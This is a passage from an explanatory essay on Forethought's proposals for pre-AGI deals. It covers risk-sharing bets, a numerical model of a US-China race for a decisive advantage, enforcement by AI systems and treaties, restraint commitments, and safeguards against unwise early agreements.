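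- **Which moral view is right.** Ava and Ben have 50 units each. Ava believes that resources would do 100 times as much good if a certain moral theory is true, which has a 10 percent chance. Ben values them equally either way. He promises her all his units if the theory is true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is false. His average rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, and the good she expects to do nearly doubles.

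The parties can make any of these deals even if they agree about the odds. Ava and Ben need someone to decide whether the theory is true, and they might agree to ask a future AI model a question they have worded in advance.

Private deals of this kind face a legal obstacle, because courts in most common-law countries will not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not exist yet. Annie and Bob could stake money they already have if governments auctioned star systems. But if governments gave every citizen a share instead, the new wealth might be far greater than anything people could stake today.

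### Dividing 10,000 units

Forethought considers deals between great powers the most promising but also the hardest to achieve. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can get its way on everything from then on. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

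Suppose also that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of *r* units is then log₁₀ *r*, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The expected utility of the race is

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

The base-10 logarithm of 100 is also 2, so the race is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

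If the United States has probability *p* of winning, the race has an expected utility of 4*p* for it, which is as good as getting 10^(4*p*) units for certain. For China, the equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units. Half of the resources has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, so the United States accepts an even split only if 4*p* is at most 3.70, or *p* is at most 0.925. By the same reasoning, China accepts only if *p* is at least 0.075. Both therefore accept an even split if the United States has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. Outside that range, the likely winner would rather race than take half, but it would still accept a larger share.

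| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The last column shows the gain from making a deal, which tends to shrink over time. Suppose the odds are even today, but within a year one side will have a 90 percent chance of winning. The gain then falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side is favored.

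Waiting also reduces the gain from an agreement, on average, when one side already leads. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favour, because its current estimate already includes any change it expects. But a shift towards more lopsided odds lowers the gain by more than an equal shift towards even odds would raise it. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

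### What the example assumes

On average, each side gets about 5,000 units from the race, the same as from an even split, so the deal benefits the two governments only because they dislike risk. If utility were the square root of resources instead of the logarithm, the race would be worth about 2,550 units to each side, and an even split would be worth twice as much as the race instead of fifty times as much. Both sides would then prefer an even split only if each side's chance of winning were between about 30 and 70 percent. Nobody knows which curve better describes a government, and leaders who would risk everything for supremacy might not want the deal.

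The example also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but a deal can still be possible if they disagree. If each government is 90 percent sure that it will win, each demands at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 is enough to satisfy both. If each is 95 percent sure, together they demand at least 12,619, so no deal is possible. Even when a deal is possible, the two sides have thousands of units to argue over and might commit themselves to incompatible demands.

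A decisive advantage may also be impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that, to gain one, a country would need several difficult technical advances to reduce the damage from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. If neither side can win outright, both have much less to insure against.

Finally, the example has only two players. Forethought argues that a future with two powers would be better for everyone than one with a single power, because people could compare the two systems and the powers could trade. But a treaty between two governments could divide up resources that other countries have as good a claim to.

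### Making the deal hold

Once one side is confident that it could take everything, it has a reason to break the deal. Courts cannot stop it, and sanctions would do little to deter a country that is about to dominate the rest. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

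The example suggests how strong enforcement would have to be. If a side with 5,000 units tries to seize all 10,000 and would be left with 1 if it failed, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92.5 percent. A side with better odds than that would refuse an even split for the same reason. Enforcement can therefore be imperfect, as long as each government still sees a real chance of failure.

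#### Growing in step

The two powers could expand gradually and keep their strength in proportion. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate while it still could. This works if each side can see what the other is doing, no single move can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Arms control has worked in a similar way. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites, and later on inspections, to verify limits on nuclear weapons. They also limited defences against missiles, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less reason to attack.

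The weakness is that a country might develop the technology for a decisive advantage without anyone noticing, whereas a missile silo is hard to hide from satellites. By the time the other side found out, it might be too late to retaliate.

#### AI systems that enforce the terms against their makers

Each government could give an AI system the power to retaliate against a breach, even if retaliation no longer served any purpose. This resembles the Soviet Perimeter system, but an AI could match its response to the size of the breach. A government could also install a system that damages its own side if the government breaks the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls one version of this "automatic degradation" and gives the example of a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centres if that country strikes first.

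The other side has to be sure the system will work as promised. It would need to inspect some of its rival's most sensitive military technology, and then make sure the rival did not alter the system or build new weapons that the system did not control.

False alarms are another danger, since an enemy could fake the evidence that sets off the punishment. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, without AI. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An override like this vote can stop a mistaken punishment, but a country with a decisive advantage might use it to avoid being punished for a real violation.

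#### A jointly built enforcer

The two powers could instead build a separate military force strong enough to punish either of them, run by AI systems that both had helped design. In the past, a world police force that strong would have been the most valuable thing anyone could capture. Forethought suggests that AI systems might resist capture better than human officers, because both sides could check how the systems were built and protect them against tampering.

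The governments could also decide together who may switch the force off. If switching it off required both governments' consent, neither could revoke the deal alone, but together they could correct a mistake they both recognized.

This plan requires solving the alignment problem, and a mistake in the enforcer could lock both sides into bad terms. Timing is also a problem, because the deal is most valuable before the intelligence explosion, when nobody has tested such an enforcer. Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine them. As a milder option, the two countries could merge some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade and currency, until each depends too much on the other to fight.

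#### Renegotiating in stages

A first agreement might cover only the resources that countries could use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it expired. States often limit agreements in this way. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that states were more likely to set a time limit when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk.

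The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides for a review instead of a time limit. Once the treaty had been in force for 30 years, any of the states that vote on Antarctic matters could call a conference to reconsider it. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The 30 years ended in 1991, but no state called a conference. The Lowy Institute notes that any of them still could, and that the parties have never formally amended the treaty.

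The review also lets a state leave, but only if the conference approves a change that then fails to take effect within two years. The state's departure takes effect two years after it gives notice.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two governments extended it for another five, according to the Kyiv Independent. It expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits informally but the United States did not respond.

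The Antarctic Treaty continues if nobody acts, whereas New START had an expiry date and needed both governments to agree on a replacement. If an AI treaty also had an expiry date, the stronger side could demand better terms when it ended, and both sides might race beforehand to become the stronger one.

### A promise of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the fear of an overwhelming winner in a different way. If other countries believe that American AI threatens their survival, they may attack before the United States finishes developing it. The paper therefore examines how the United States could commit to leaving them intact, even if it became able to crush them. One country can make this commitment by itself, unlike a commitment to divide resources.

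In the example, even this modest promise would raise the value of the race to each side from 100 units to about 316, because the loser would keep the 10 units it has today instead of being left with 1. An even split would be worth far more, but the winner would also have to give up far more to keep its word.

The promise is hard to believe because a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made immensely rich, and because the country's leaders may be replaced or changed by power. In the paper's model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too.

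One possible penalty is the loss of AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. To avoid the loss, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than defeating the rival alone but perhaps not hard enough to deter an attack.

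Another proposal is to build weapons that cannot strike first. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attacks has to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to track its location, so its limits would be easier to check. But neither would reassure a rival if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to strike first.

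These measures can prevent a war without removing all doubt about the promise. Suppose the rival would lose 30 by attacking now and 100 if the United States crushed it later. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 30 percent, so measures that lower its estimate from 40 to 25 percent prevent the war. However, they still leave one country in control of almost everything.

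### Deciding before anyone is wise enough

The main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought takes this seriously but separates two kinds of regret. Someone whose house never burns down may wish he had not bought insurance, but buying it was still sensible. The objection concerns the second kind, in which people later realize that they reasoned poorly even given what they could have known at the time. For example, someone might sell his claim to future resources because he cannot imagine what he would do with them.

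In the 1990s, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the country's wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake could be worse after an intelligence explosion if people could no longer work to earn back what they had lost.

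The objection is even stronger when governments make the deal. Annie and Bob risk only their own resources, but a few officials would bind citizens who never agreed to it, including people not yet born.

The numerical example also makes the decision look simpler than it would be. Both powers know every possible outcome and are unsure only which will happen. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O’Keefe points out that people making agreements before advanced AI may not know what the possibilities are, as if they were rolling a die without knowing how many sides it had. Even a possibility they had thought of might turn out to be very unfamiliar.

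O'Keefe gives the example of a business that rented a neon sign on a long contract before wartime rules restricted lighting at night. To avoid getting stuck with such terms, he recommends that the parties agree in advance to be bound by certain later decisions and set limits on those decisions now. A treaty could, for instance, promise each power "a fair share" of any new kind of resource and name an arbitrator to decide what that means. But a vaguer promise requires the weaker side to trust the arbitrator more.

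Refusing all early deals also has permanent effects. If one power wins the race, the loser will have no chance to negotiate once everyone is wiser. The objection is therefore strongest against deals that lock in more than they need to.

### What the safeguards cost

Forethought favours allowing the most promising deals gradually, with safeguards. Each safeguard reduces the damage from a mistake, but most also weaken the commitment. The table applies some of them to the two powers' deal, again assuming even odds and logarithmic utility. In the two rows about expiry, the deal ends when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the two powers then negotiate a new one.

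| Agreement | What it is worth to each side |
|---|---|
| No deal | 100 |
| Permanent even split | 5,000 |
| The winner gives up 10 percent | 3,000 |
| The winner gives up 1 percent | 1,000 |
| Even split that an adjudicator cancels half the time | 707 |
| Deal that expires, after which both sides share the gain from a new one equally | 4,587 |
| Deal that expires, after which the leader takes all the gain | 158 |

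Expiry dates allow the parties to correct a mistake, but they also remove protection when the weaker side needs it most. The last two rows show that the value of the first deal depends almost entirely on the second negotiation. If the leader can dictate terms then, the first deal is worth little more than no deal.

**Caps** limit how much anyone can stake. Forethought suggests a cap might be set at, say, 10 percent of a person's future resources. In the example, this cap keeps about three fifths of the benefit of an even split, because the first units matter most to a side that has lost almost everything. The fraction is about the same if utility is the square root of resources. A cap also makes the deal easier to enforce, since the winner has less to gain by breaking it. Ava loses more from a cap because she cares about the total amount of good she can do, so if she and Ben could trade only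 a tenth as much, she would get only a tenth of the benefit.

**Tests of understanding** would let people make a deal only if they could show that they knew what they were giving up. A commitment made after passing would be as strong as one made without a test. People who failed would be unable to make the deal, including some who would have gained from it. People would also find it hard to agree on what a test of good judgement should contain, and no one could require two great powers to take it. A test also couldn't show that people understood possibilities that nobody had thought of.

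**Voiding clauses** would let a later adjudicator, perhaps an AI model the parties choose in advance, cancel a deal that was unwise when they made it. Courts already cancel some contracts for mistakes or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Careless people might leave out voluntary clauses, so Forethought suggests making them compulsory for some deals.

Of the four safeguards, a voiding clause changes the commitment most, because it lets someone other than the creditor cancel it. Anyone who did badly out of a deal would have a reason to claim it was unwise from the start. The adjudicator would have to ignore how things turned out and judge the deal only by what the parties could have known when they made it. And if the winner could influence the adjudicator, it could use the clause to escape the deal just when the loser needed the deal to hold.
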